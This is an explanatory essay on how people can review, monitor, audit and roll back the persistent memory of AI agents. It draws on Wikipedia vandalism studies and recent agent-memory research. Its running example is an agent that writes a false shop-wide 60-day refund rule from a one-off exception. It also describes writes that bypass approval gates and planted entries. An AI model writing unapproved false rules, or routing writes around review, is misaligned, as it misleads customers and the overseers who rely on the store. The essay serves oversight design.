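In the refund case, keeping the latest value would preserve the false note. The job might catch the error if it reads the session in which the manager made the exception. But the developer chooses the sessions, and if they leave that one out, the job has little evidence besides two conflicting sentences.

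The output can be easier to review than the raw store. jc-aiwiki, a third-party site with notes on an Anthropic workshop, reports that the developer console shows a diff of the job's changes. The site also describes a demonstration at another Anthropic talk, in which dreaming merged five redundant entries into one, removed an outdated entry and added a note that it had verified something against a transcript. Such a note helps a reviewer find the evidence, but it doesn't mean that a person confirmed the entry, only that a model checked it.

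When dreaming launched, it could update memory automatically, or developers could review changes before they took effect, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). In the current documentation, both options use the same kind of job. The developer specifies the inputs, the model and any instructions, and the job always produces a separate memory store. For review, a person reads this store before attaching it to the next sessions, while for automatic updates, the developer's own script attaches it when the job finishes.

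The workshop recommended a nightly routine in which a job processes recent sessions, the next day's sessions use its output, and the developer retires the old store. The notes suggest checking the diff before retiring it. If agents are already using the new store by then, the human is on the loop, even though the old store is still available. A script needs to check that the job succeeded, because a failed or cancelled job leaves a store with partial contents.

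Reviewing the dream's output doesn't cover the agents' ordinary writes. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, an agent with write access to a store writes directly to it, and those writes reach other sessions that share the store. The 60-day note could therefore mislead agents all day before a dream began, even if a person carefully reviewed every dream.

### How much one decision should cover

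A reviewer might approve or reject a single write, a batch of changes, or a rewritten version of the whole store. Larger units make some errors easier to see and others harder.

| Unit reviewed | What a diff reveals | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Single write | The exact wording and the entry it replaces | Changes that look harmless separately but add up |
| Batch of changes | Duplicates, contradictions and repeated mistakes | One bad change among many good ones |
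| Whole-store rewrite | The complete set of entries agents would read | A lost condition among hundreds of moved or reworded lines |

Reviewing single writes makes it easiest to compare each entry with its source, but reviewers can miss damage that builds up over several edits. Suppose an entry begins as "a manager may approve refunds up to day 60 in exceptional cases". One edit removes "in exceptional cases", and a later one shortens the rest to "refunds up to day 60". A reviewer might accept each small cut as a tidier version of the last. A batch diff comparing the first wording with the final one would show much more clearly that the entry had lost both the manager's approval and the limit to exceptional cases.

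Batches also help reviewers notice when several notes rest on the same case. Their main weakness arises when the reviewer must approve or reject the whole batch at once. If a batch contains 59 useful changes and one false refund rule, rejecting it loses the useful changes, and approving it puts the false rule into effect. The reviewer should be able to see all the changes together but decide on each one separately.

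Whole-store rewrites are the hardest changes to check with an ordinary line-by-line diff. If a model moves an entry to another file without changing it, the diff shows a deletion and an addition. Reorganising a store of 400 one-line entries could produce 400 of each, and an entry that lost a condition would look much like the other 399.

Experiments on long documents suggest this is a real danger. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, such as accounting ledgers and recipes. Each model made a complex edit and was then told to reverse it, so a perfect model would have restored the original. After 20 steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had corrupted 25% of the content on average. The damage came from sparse but severe errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, scored 97% after two steps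 and 81% after 20, so a check after the first edit would have missed most of the eventual loss.

Newer models have replaced these, and the edits were deliberately demanding, so the 25% figure doesn't predict how much dreaming would corrupt. For review, the kind of error matters more than the rate, because a few serious mistakes surrounded by correct text are hard to spot. Laban and colleagues could also measure every loss by comparing the result with the original, whereas a reorganised memory store is supposed to differ from the old one. Tools for making targeted edits didn't help, as the four models tested with them scored about six points lower on average and still tended to write out whole files.

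Software could make these rewrites easier to review by linking each new entry to the old entries it replaces and listing any old entries with no replacement. The reviewer would then have a batch of small diffs and a list of information that may have been lost. If a model creates the links, the reviewer needs to check them too, since a new entry can link to the right old entry and still omit that old entry's most important condition.

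### Delayed, outdated and conflicting proposals

A gate delays true entries as well as false ones, and a longer queue extends the delay. If the shop extends its refund window to 45 days on a Friday and the support lead doesn't review the agent's proposed update until Monday, the agent will spend the weekend treating customers on day 40 as exceptions who need a manager's approval.

Hiding pending changes can also fill the queue with duplicates. *Uni-Mem* (2026), a system that trains agents to manage memory, requires an agent to search for related entries and see the results before it creates, updates or deletes anything. That rule should prevent many duplicates in an ordinary store, but if searches skip pending changes, ten sessions could each find nothing and propose the same update. The software could avoid this by searching the queue when it checks for duplicates but not when an agent looks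 for facts to act on.

Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions*, go further and give pending and rejected claims their own places in memory. In their example, the system receives an unconfirmed report that a woman named Mia has been promoted. It keeps her current position as the accepted fact and stores the promotion as pending. Ignoring the report would leave the accepted facts just as correct, but the system would have no pending claim to accept when confirmation arrived. If a later consolidation proposes the 60-day note again, a record of rejected claims lets the software show the next reviewer that someone has already rejected it.

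Xiao and colleagues also trained a model to sort claims into these categories. On their test set, it produced exactly the right memory 66% of the time, and 25% of the entries it added or revised as accepted facts should not have been accepted. It outperformed the five methods they compared it with, all of which used the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models may do better, but this one is better suited to organising a queue than to making the final decision.

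A proposal can also become outdated while it waits. Suppose that on Monday an agent proposes a clearer wording of the 30-day rule, and on Tuesday a manager changes the rule to 45 days. If the support lead approves Monday's proposal on Thursday, and the software writes the saved text without checking for later changes, the rule goes back to 30 days, even though the lead meant to approve only a change of wording.

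Anthropic provides a check that can prevent this. An update can include a hash, a short fingerprint of the entry text the update was based on. The store applies the update only if the current text has the same fingerprint. An approval tool could save the fingerprint with each proposal and check it when the reviewer clicks "approve". If it no longer matches, the reviewer needs to see a new diff. The tool shouldn't resubmit the change automatically, because the reviewer approved a comparison with text that has since changed. The fingerprint covers only one entry, so checking it wouldn't detect a change to a related rule elsewhere.

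Dreaming can cause a larger version of the same problem. The job works from a copy of the store, and agents may keep writing to the original while the job runs and the output awaits review. If the developer then replaces the original with the output, new sessions lose access to those later notes. Attaching both stores keeps the notes but brings back the duplicates and outdated entries that the job removed. A simpler solution is to make the original read-only until someone has accepted or rejected the output.

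Two proposals can conflict even if both were current when agents submitted them. One agent might propose a 60-day window and another a 45-day window, both based on the 30-day rule. If the reviewer sees each diff separately and approves both, the second may overwrite the first, or both may go live as separate entries. A fingerprint check would catch two edits to the same entry but not two new entries that contradict each other. *StateFuse* (2026), a memory design for systems with several agents, keeps both values and shows the conflict when something reads them, instead of silently choosing one.

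Version-control software offers a partial solution. Shekar, Abhishek and Krishnan (2026), in *GitOfThoughts*, stored agents' lessons in git, which many programmers use to track changes to code. When they combined two memories containing deliberately contradictory lessons, git reported conflicts, whereas simply joining the files kept both lessons without warning. However, git compares text rather than meaning, so it can flag different edits to the same line but would not flag contradictory refund rules in separate files.

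### Writes that skip the gate

Some tools deliberately let certain changes skip approval. *agent-memory*, an open-source tool for coding agents, applies working notes immediately and holds only lasting categories, such as conventions and decisions, for review. This is reasonable if working notes are temporary. But if the shop's agent filed the 60-day sentence as a working note and later sessions read it, the false rule would take effect without approval.

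Expiry in memorywire can also remove entries without approval, even when the developer has required approval for ordinary deletion. In three of its five storage systems, an expiry request with no conditions matches every entry, while the other two reject the request. Munirathinam calls matching every entry "the wrong default". The review interface is open to anyone who can reach it unless the developer sets an access token, so someone other than the intended reviewer could approve a write.

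A write can pass through an approval gate without a human in the loop if another agent makes the decision. alphaonedev's *The governance gate* describes a system in which a pending write can go to a human, another agent or a group that must reach consensus.

A person may also approve something other than the stored entry. *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (2026) proposes sharing memory from a coding session only after the resulting code has passed review and become part of the main project. This is a useful filter, but a reviewer can correctly accept the code without checking the lesson the agent drew from writing it.

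The most reliable way to close these routes is to deny the agent write access to the live store. Anthropic lets developers attach a store as read-only, so the filesystem rejects the agent's writes. A developer could give each session a separate, empty store for proposals and have a person copy approved entries into the main one. The agent could still read its unapproved notes during that session, but they wouldn't reach later sessions unless the developer attached the proposal store again.

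## Monitoring after a change takes effect

When the refund note goes live without approval, the software logs the write. A person examines the entry if the write triggers an alert, a reviewer happens to pick the entry in a routine audit, or a customer complains about something the agent did because of it. The person then keeps the entry, corrects it or restores the earlier text. If nothing prompts a review, the entry stays live and looks the same as one that somebody has checked and found correct.

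### What the log records

In Claude's managed-agent memory, every change to an entry creates a new version that later changes cannot overwrite. According to Anthropic, developers can use these versions to see who changed what and when, and read the full text at each point. The version history outlasts the entry, so deleting the 60-day sentence would not delete the record of it. A developer can redact an old version, for instance to remove a leaked password, but the history still shows who made the change and when.

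Each version identifies the user, service account, API key or agent session that made the change. Anthropic fixes this identity when the change is made, so the log may point to a session that has since been deleted. If the session still exists, a supervisor can trace the 60-day sentence to the conversation in which the manager made an exception. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, memory updates also appear in the developer console as session events.

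The service has no restore command, so a developer undoes a change by retrieving the older text and writing it back, which creates another version. Summaries that repeat the error need separate repairs. Anthropic keeps versions for 30 days and keeps the most recent ones even after that. A refund rule that changes once a year will probably keep its history, but if an agent rewords the rule every night, the original wording may be gone after a month. A shop can also lose the history if it switches to the output of a dreaming job and deletes the old store, because the versions belong to that store. Developers who need a longer record can export it.

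A log like this makes an error easy to investigate once someone suspects it, but does little to help anyone notice it. The entry for the false refund note looks like the entry for any other update.

### How errors come to someone's attention

A live alert is a message that software sends when a write matches a rule or a classifier rates it as suspicious. *Building automated vandalism detection tools for Wikidata* (2017) describes how classifiers narrow the many edits Wikipedia receives each day to the small percentage most likely to be vandalism. Volunteers who patrol new edits then have less work, and articles spend less time vandalised. The paper adapts the method to Wikidata, a knowledge base that stores facts as structured statements.

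An incorrect entry such as "the refund window is 60 days" can look normal in a shop's knowledge base, unlike much vandalism, so a classifier trained on suspicious wording would probably miss it. A simple rule would do better, such as alerting the support lead whenever an agent changes a number in a policy entry.

Subtler faults are harder to detect automatically. Bayer and Bri review an experiment in *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias* in which language models tried to identify edits that broke Wikipedia's neutrality policy. The models were right 64% of the time, while guessing would score 50%. They included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so current models may do much better. Neutrality is also a vaguer standard than whether a refund rule matches the shop's policy.

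An alert triggered only by writes will also miss entries that go out of date without being edited. Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that saves a project's target date as December 15. The official schedule then moves to November 18, and a week later the assistant still answers "December 15". Microsoft proposes checking such dates against the official system before using them. A shop could similarly compare its agent's refund rule with the published policy every night, which would catch both the false 60-day note and an outdated 30-day rule.

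Complaints can reveal a bad entry without detection software, but they arrive only after the entry has affected someone who noticed and objected. Few customers complain about an error in their favor, such as a refund they weren't owed.

Consumer assistants also let users inspect what the system has stored about them. ChatGPT builds much of its memory through a background process that selects information from past chats. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, OpenAI calls this process "dreaming", the same name Anthropic uses for its own feature. OpenAI reported that long-term accuracy rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, so users still have many errors to correct.

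OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes how users can check and correct ChatGPT's memory, though the controls vary by plan and region. A user can open a summary of what is stored and either type a correction or highlight a passage to change. Some replies list the past chats, saved memories, files or emails that contributed to them. Some users can switch back to an older system that lists saved memories and lets them delete each one. Some plans also include version history. Campbell (2026) reported in *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* that Google introduced this ability for Gemini users in November 2026.

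These pages don't show everything. OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details, including those from sources it doesn't display individually, and that the list of sources may not include every factor behind a reply. In *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, Caswell (2026) points out that the profile can include things the user never typed. A user could therefore correct every visible error and still get replies influenced by a hidden one.

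The removal options are also easy to misunderstand. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a fact but doesn't delete the source. Deleting a chat may leave a saved memory that came from it, and deleting the memory doesn't delete the chat, so to remove a fact the user has to delete both, along with any copy in files or connected apps.

Users can easily check facts about themselves, such as whether they are vegetarian, but they are much less useful for reviewing shared knowledge. A customer who saw the 60-day rule in a list would have no reason to doubt it.

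Alerts, complaints and memory lists point reviewers to entries that a person or program has singled out. In a periodic audit, a reviewer instead checks randomly chosen entries, including those that have never caused trouble.

### Exposure time

Exposure time is how long a wrong entry can be read and acted on before someone corrects it. It has two parts:

$$E = T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{correct}}$$

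$T_{\text{notice}}$ is the time from when the entry is both live and false until someone recognises the error, and $T_{\text{correct}}$ is the time from then until the system stops using the wrong version. If requests that the entry would affect arrive at a steady rate of $\lambda$ per day, the expected number of wrong outcomes is about $\lambda E$.

Wikipedia provides some of the best measurements of these delays, because most edits to the English edition go live at once and the site keeps their history. ClueBot NG, a program that automatically reverses vandalism there, went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used these outages as natural experiments to compare how quickly Wikipedia reversed bad edits with and without the bot.

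During the outages, other editors and tools eventually reversed the bad edits that the bot would have handled, but the time to reversal almost doubled. The Signpost's *WikiSym 2013 retrospective* (2013), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, notes that most automated reversals happened within a minute of the edit and that no other tool filled this early role during the outages, so the bot's main contribution was speed. A shop shouldn't count on the same eventual recovery if its automatic checks fail, because Wikipedia had many volunteers looking at its edits and the shop may have one support lead.

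Errors that pass the first check can last much longer. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) examined 21,218 hoax articles that editors had flagged and deleted from the English Wikipedia. Volunteers patrolled new articles after they went live, 80% of them within an hour and 95% within a day. The study measured how long each hoax lasted after this patrol before an editor flagged it.

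| Time since patrol | Share of eventually detected hoaxes flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% |
| 1 day | 92% |
| 1 week | 94% |
| 1 month | 96% |
| 1 year | about 99% |

Correction usually added a short further delay. Editors deleted 88% of the hoaxes within a day of flagging them and 99% within a month.

The median hoax lasted less than an hour after patrol, but the 4% that lasted longest account for at least 85% of the total time that hoaxes were live after patrol. In a group of 100 hoaxes that follows the percentages in the table, the 96 flagged within a month would be live for a total of about 80 days if each lasted as long as the table allows. Of the other four, three would last at least a month and one at least a year, for a total of at least 455 days. Halving the survival time of every hoax caught within an hour would halve the median but barely change the total.

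Only 8% of hoaxes lasted a day after patrol, but those that did had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. One would expect this if patrol removes the obvious hoaxes and leaves the convincing ones. The same probably applies to an agent's memory, where an old entry might have lasted only because it looks plausible.

Readers also did not reliably expose popular hoaxes. Hoaxes with more daily views tended to be shorter-lived, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and long-lived hoaxes collected more views in total. Kumar and colleagues found 375 hoaxes with more than 1,000 views and 24 with more than 10,000.

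These figures probably understate how long false information lasts. They include only hoaxes that someone caught, and the researchers' classifier later found others that nobody had discovered. They also exclude false sentences in otherwise accurate articles, because Wikipedia had no way to tag a single false fact. The refund note is more like one of those sentences than an invented article.

Some ways of summarising delays hide the slow cases. In a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where Wikipedia's developers track their work, an analyst calculated average reversal times after leaving out those over 48 hours. A participant also suggested using the geometric mean, which reduces the influence of very large values. Both methods help describe a typical reversal but are unsuitable for measuring total exposure to errors. If 99 errors last an hour each and one lasts a year, the median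 is one hour, the geometric mean is 66 minutes and the ordinary mean is almost 89 hours. A team that monitors stored knowledge should report the median, the slowest few percent of correction times and the age of the oldest error it found.

*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018) measured how long it took one Wikipedia bot to reverse another's edit. The median was 62 days across the languages studied, and in the English edition it rose from 26 days in 2008 to 299 in 2016. This increase doesn't necessarily mean that monitoring got worse, because according to the paper, slow reversals often reflect a different kind of activity from conflict over an edit.

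The age of a stored entry can differ greatly from its exposure time. Suppose a shop extends its refund window from 30 to 45 days on a Friday, and someone replaces the two-year-old entry the following Tuesday. The log records that the old entry lasted two years, but it was wrong for only four days.

### What a random audit can show

A random audit estimates how many entries in a store are wrong. Suppose reviewers check 300 randomly chosen entries, find no errors and miss none. If the true error rate is $p$, and the store is large, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time satisfies:

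$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.00994$$

The auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. The calculation assumes that they chose the 300 entries at random from all the live entries. Checking the 300 newest or the 300 most popular would not support the same conclusion about the rest.

One of Claude's memory stores holds up to 2,000 entries, so even if a clean audit of 300 puts the error rate below 1%, a full store could still contain nearly 20 false ones. The 1% figure also assumes that reviewers miss nothing. If they recognise only half of the wrong entries they examine, the same audit would show only that the rate is below about 2%.

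Auditors should also decide what they want to estimate, because that determines how to sample. A random sample of entries gives each one equal weight, whether agents read it once a year or a hundred times a day. To estimate how often agents receive false information, auditors would sample from the log of reads instead. That sample would include frequently read entries more often, but it might miss a rare, serious mistake.

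Random audits are much better at measuring an error rate than at finding a particular error. If a reviewer checks a fresh random sample of 50 of 2,000 entries each week, the 60-day note has a 2.5% chance of being checked in any given week. After ten weeks, there is a 78% chance that nobody has checked it.

### Why alerts cannot count the errors they miss

Suppose a store receives 2,000 writes in a month. The alert system flags 100, and a reviewer finds that 40 of those are false. The team now knows that 40% of the alerts were correct, but it knows nothing about the 1,900 writes that raised no alert. The system caught every false write if none of those 1,900 is false, but only a tenth of them if 360 are, and the alerts would look the same either way.

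If alerts fall from 100 a month to 50, the agent may be making fewer mistakes, or its mistakes may have become harder for the system to detect, so tracking the number of alerts over time doesn't show whether the agent has improved.

Reviewers can estimate the missing number from a random sample of the unflagged writes. If they check 300 and find three false ones, the estimated error rate is 1%, or about 19 errors in 1,900. The system would then have caught 40 of roughly 59 errors, or 68%. Three errors in 300 are compatible with a rate from about 0.2% to 2.9%, so the share caught could be between about 42% and 91%. This estimate is imprecise but far more informative than the alerts alone.

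### The refund entry from first use to complaint

Suppose the shop's support lead can see and edit the agent's memory but relies on complaints to find errors. Starting three weeks after the agent saves the note, about one customer a week asks for a refund 31 to 60 days after purchase.

| Days after the write | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent replaces the 30-day rule with the 60-day sentence. The log records the change, and no alert is set up to respond to it. |
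| 21 | A customer asks for a refund 45 days after purchase, and the agent pays it. |
| 28 to 63 | Six more customers receive refunds they were not owed. None of them complains. |
| 70 | A customer complains that the agent promised a 60-day window but staff at the counter refused a refund on day 50. |
| 72 | The support lead finds the note in the log, reads the original conversation and restores the 30-day rule. |

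The exposure time is 72 days, with 70 days to notice the error and two to correct it. The agent paid seven wrong refunds before anyone noticed. Correcting the entry within minutes of the complaint would have shortened the exposure by less than 3%. The complaint also came partly by luck, because the counter staff would have paid the refund too if they had used the same agent.

A nightly comparison with the published policy would have found the note before any customer was affected, and so would a weekly set of test questions that included a refund request on day 45. A support lead who read every policy change in the log within a few days could also have caught it in time, without any special software.

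### When monitoring amounts to no oversight

A complete log provides oversight only if someone reads it. Nobody checked the shop's refund entry until the complaint arrived, even though the support lead could have opened the log on any day. Assigning someone to watch helps only if they have time to examine what they see, and long periods of monitoring also strain people's attention.

The person watching also needs the authority to intervene. A support lead might recognise the false rule on Friday evening but have to wait until Monday for an engineer to change it, while the agent keeps paying refunds all weekend. With permission to pause the agent or disable the entry, the lead could stop the harm, even if someone else had to decide on the correct wording.

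Harm can also come faster than any person can respond. In the timeline above, the first wrong refund came 21 days after the write, so a weekly check would have been frequent enough. But suppose that during a sale the agent handles 300 affected requests an hour and pays each refund immediately. A supervisor who responded to an alert within ten minutes would still be too late to stop about 50 payments. If those payments can't be recovered, the supervisor can only limit further losses, and preventing the first 50 would have required checking the entry before it went live.

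## Tracing and undoing a bad entry

Once the support lead knows that the 60-day note is wrong, restoring the 30-day rule takes one edit. The rest of the cleanup takes longer because the lead has to work out where the note came from, which other entries repeat it and which refunds the agent paid because of it. Much of this is possible only if the system recorded the right information before anyone suspected an error.

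### What makes an entry reviewable

A reviewer can see what an entry claims only if its content is readable. Its provenance, the record of which source, session and process produced it, leads the reviewer to the evidence for it. Its version history shows the earlier wording, and a link to the decisions it influenced shows whom it affected.

People can rarely recall this information. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents keep and govern information between tasks, cites an audit of 2,050 entries in ChatGPT's memory, 96% of which the system had created without the user asking.

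The storage format determines how much a reviewer can see without extra tools. A graph of facts stores short statements that link two things, such as "refund window" and "30 days". A vector store keeps passages along with lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so software can find similar passages. Model weights can hold facts too, but only as patterns spread across many numbers.

| Format | Readable content | Provenance | Version history | Link to decisions |
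|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text files | Yes | Only if the writer adds it | Easy to add with a tool such as git | Needs a separate log |
| Graph of facts | Yes, as short statements | Can sit alongside each fact | Some graphs keep replaced facts and their dates | Needs a separate log |
| Vector store | The passages, but not the numbers | Often names the source, but summaries may lose it | Usually none | Needs a separate log |
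| Model weights | No | None for individual facts | Saved copies of the model, but not of single facts | None for individual facts |

Text files are the easiest to read, but each entry needs a source line, and later rewrites have to keep it.

Graphs can preserve more history. Engram, a memory system in the survey, records both when a fact was true and when the system learned it. Suppose a shop extends its refund window from 30 to 45 days on March 1, but nobody updates the agent's memory until March 5. A reviewer looking into a refund the agent refused on March 3 could see that the policy allowed 45 days but the agent still had the 30-day rule. If the memory kept only the latest value, the refusal would look like a mistake in the agent's reasoning.

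Weights are the hardest to correct, because a developer can't delete one fact from them like a row from a table. Some systems confine new learning to a small add-on set of weights. Removing the add-on undoes a bad update but also erases everything else stored there.

To link entries to decisions, the system has to log which entries it retrieved each time the agent acted. Even then, a retrieved entry may not have changed the outcome. Suppose the agent retrieved the 60-day note before paying 40 refunds, and 28 of those customers had asked within 30 days. The note can then account for at most 12 wrong payments.

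### A record built for tracing

Ding and colleagues propose storing each entry as a record with eight fields:

$$s = \langle v, a, c, m, p, r, k, \tau \rangle$$

Most memory systems explicitly represent only the first field, the value. The table shows what all eight could contain for an accurate version of the refund note.

| Field | What it holds | Refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Value ($v$) | What the entry says | A manager approved a refund on day 60 |
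| Authority ($a$) | What permits the entry to influence actions | The manager's approval of this refund |
| Scope ($c$) | The users, tools, times and groups it applies to | This customer and this purchase |
| Mutability ($m$) | Whether the system can revise it, replace it, let it fade or must leave it alone | Locked, because it records a past event |
| Provenance ($p$) | Its sources and the steps that produced it | The support case, summarised by the agent |
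| Recoverability ($r$) | Links to the decisions and effects it influenced | None yet |
| Actionability ($k$) | Whether it is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act | Evidence |
| Time ($\tau$) | A timestamp that places it in order | When the agent wrote it |

Software could use these fields to catch the original mistake. If a note states a shop-wide rule but its authority covers only one refund, the software could refuse to apply the note to other customers. This works only if the fields are accurate, and an agent that wrongly turns an exception into a rule may also enter "all customers" under scope and "policy" under actionability. Developers can reduce this risk by having software copy the authority and provenance from the session log instead of asking the model to supply them.

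The survey also sets rules for how a system rewrites, deletes and acts on records. Under its provenance rule, consolidation may shorten an entry but must keep enough of the source chain for someone to verify, attribute and revise the result. A summary that reads "refunds up to day 60" would therefore need a link to the note, and through it to the support case. The survey cites an experiment by Kwon in which a memory that kept an outdated conclusion but dropped its source did worse than an empty memory.

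The deletion rule requires removing the information from every copy and derived entry, including summaries, search indexes and cached prompts. Otherwise it can come back. Shah and colleagues, whom the survey also cites, found that supposedly forgotten information resurfaced when they asked about it indirectly or under another name.

The rollback rule requires every action to link to the records that justified it, so that someone who finds a bad record can trace it to a limited list of decisions to repair. The system has to save this link when the agent acts, because the entries the agent read may have changed by the time someone finds the error.

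These rules depend on one another, because if a summary drops a link, a later deletion can't follow it. They can also conflict. A log that nobody can alter is good evidence of what happened, but nobody can erase a customer's personal data from it on request. One compromise is to remove the content but keep the record of the change, as Anthropic's redaction feature does.

Ding and colleagues tested these ideas in a small pilot that put seven systems through nine situations, such as a deletion request and the rollback of an external action. Three systems that stored the full text of events each met 7 of 15 requirements. They could report that someone had deleted a value, but they failed to log a rollback because they had no field for one. The Mem0 package met only 3 because it extracted short facts and discarded details that the requirements needed. A simple program that applied the rules directly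 met all 15.

Switching language models didn't raise the score of a system that had the whole event history in its prompt, which suggests the missing records were the problem. However, the researchers wrote both the rules and the test. The pilot shows what ordinary text stores leave out, but it doesn't measure how often deployed products fail.

### How much research covers rollback

The survey coded 435 works by the stages of memory they address, and a work could count for several stages. Retrieval appears in 269 works, writing in 200, audit in 88, validation in 87 and rollback in 27 (about 6%).

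These are counts of research works, so they don't show how many products offer rollback or how well it works. Most of the 87 works address validation only indirectly, by filtering what the agent retrieves, so 87 is not a count of approval gates. It also doesn't show whether a person or a program does the checking.

The rollback figure is also uncertain. In a sample of 236 works, two coders agreed that 11 covered rollback and disagreed about another 8. The researchers searched especially hard for work on governance and recovery, so 6% may overstate rollback's share of the wider literature. They may also have missed relevant work that uses different terms. Still, a few coding errors could not explain the gap between 269 and 27.

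The 27 works also cover very different operations: reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect outside the system, such as a payment. The survey found none that reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption, or what resources it used. It does describe CRAB, which saves and restores agents' working state and raised the rate of correct recovery from 8% to 100%. But restoring a saved state correctly differs from finding everything a false entry caused.

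### Restoring the rule, repairing what repeats it and reversing its effects

Suppose the shop discovers the 60-day note after the agent has used it to write a summary of refund practice, draft a reply template promising customers 60 days, and pay the 12 wrong refunds. Restoring the 30-day rule won't correct the summary or the template, or reverse the refunds.

Before the old rule is restored, someone has to check it against current policy. If the shop extended its window to 45 days in the meantime, going back to 30 would replace one error with another. Restoring the single entry is also safer than restoring the whole memory store, because a copy from before the note would lack every correct entry the agent has saved since.

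Next, the shop has to find the entries that repeat the error. A text search for "60 days" would find the reply template but miss a summary that says "two months". Recorded links would lead to both. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026), a method for repairing derived entries, first withdraws everything the bad entry affected. It restores rebuilt entries only after validating them and repairing any entries they depend on. The agent would stop sending the 60-day template at once, even if the replacement took an hour. But the method assumes complete provenance, so a summary that had lost its link to the note would stay in use.

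Systems seem to do badly without this kind of help. The survey cites a benchmark by Jung and colleagues that includes a test of whether a change reaches the entries that depend on it. Current systems scored 3% on that test.

The refunds are harder to undo because the shop can't delete a payment. It can ask the 12 customers to return the money, which is a new action with its own drawbacks, or it can accept the loss. Software can list the other customers who received the template but haven't yet asked for a refund, but a manager has to decide whether to honour the 60-day promise for them.

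The shop should also mark the 12 payments as errors in the agent's records, so that a later consolidation is less likely to infer the 60-day rule from them again.

Recovery can itself cause harm. The survey describes work by Zheng and colleagues on agents that resume from a saved state. Suppose the agent pays a refund, crashes, and is restored to the moment before the payment. It may send the refund again in a slightly different form, which the payment service treats as a new request, or reuse an approval that covered only the first payment. Zheng and colleagues address this by recording irreversible effects and reusing the recorded result instead of repeating the request. The shop could add a simpler safeguard by having its payment system reject a second refund for the same purchase.

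### Which derived entries need repair

Rebuilding everything that depended on a bad entry is thorough but can waste effort. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* measured how much of this work is necessary. In its main simulation, an assistant drew yes-or-no conclusions from 24 facts about a supply chain, and the researchers later corrected the six facts that were wrong. Only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact needed repair.

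A conclusion can survive a correction if it has other support. Suppose the agent stored the conclusion that the day-60 customer was entitled to a refund, based on the 60-day rule and the manager's approval. The approval is enough by itself, so the conclusion still holds after someone corrects the rule. The paper calls a set of sources that is sufficient by itself a certificate, because it guarantees the conclusion whatever the other sources contain. If the system records only the link to the approval, it can safely leave the conclusion alone until the approval changes.

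The researchers had a language model record only the sources it judged to support each conclusion. Repairs that followed these links reached only about half of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact in the longest chains of reasoning, but they reached 95–100% of the conclusions that needed repair across all chain lengths. Repairs that followed the same number of randomly chosen links reached about two-thirds of those needing repair. In runs where the assistant recalculated its answers after each correction, following the model's links took about 44% fewer recalculations than following the full set, with nearly the same final accuracy.

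Another way to choose links is to record one only if changing that source alone would change the conclusion. This misses links when a conclusion has more than one sufficient source. In the refund example, the rule and the approval each support the refund, so changing just one would not change the conclusion. The system would record no link to either source, and it would miss the conclusion if both later proved wrong. Links chosen this way reached 83–85% of the conclusions that needed repair.

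Selective repair didn't save computation overall in these short tasks. Choosing the links with one model took about 100,000 tokens per run and saved only 2,000 to 2,500 tokens of repair work. The benefit also shrinks when conclusions have no backup support. On a public benchmark where each answer required a chain of lookups, 94–100% of the stored intermediate answers that depended on an updated fact also changed.

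Leaving such answers in memory sharply lowered accuracy. In 38 cases where an update made a stored intermediate answer wrong, one model was 55% accurate when the answer was kept and 92% accurate when it was never stored. For another model, the figures were 76% and 97%. The refund template resembles these cases because it depends on one rule and has to change when that rule does.

The study didn't test two parts of the shop's problem. The researchers supplied every correction, so the systems never had to find an error. The study also didn't cover free-form summaries, in which one sentence may combine several sources and drop a condition from each.

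### Recovering from planted entries

PurgeBench, a benchmark by Munirathinam, tests whether a procedure can clean a store after an attacker has planted harmful entries. It adds 30 of these in five classes, applies the procedure and calculates a score:

$$RC = \frac{2EU}{E+U}\times R$$

$E$ measures how thoroughly the procedure removes the planted entries, $U$ how much of the store's usefulness remains, and $R$ how well the store resists their return. The fraction is the harmonic mean of $E$ and $U$, which is low if either one is low. A procedure therefore scores zero if it wipes the store, since nothing useful remains, or if it does nothing, since the planted entries remain. A procedure with $E=0.8$, $U=0.9$ and $R=0.75$ would score about 0.64.

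Munirathinam tested seven procedures on the standard store of memorywire, the message format with the approval step. The best one, which deleted every entry from an untrusted source, scored 0.64 and removed four of the five classes. Content detectors from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, scored 0.036, close to doing nothing. They look for signs of injected instructions and leaked secrets, so they have little to detect in a plausible false statement.

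The fifth class was false claims embedded in otherwise legitimate entries from trusted sources. No non-destructive automatic method removed any of them, because deleting the whole entry would also delete its true information. memorywire's recovery tool sets aside suspicious entries from trusted sources for a person to review. Munirathinam suggests that future tools could cut out only the false part, though software would first have to identify it.

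The shop's error most resembles this fifth class. The note came from a real support case handled by the shop's own agent, so deleting entries from untrusted sources would leave it in place. A reviewer would have to trace the note back to the conversation to find the error.

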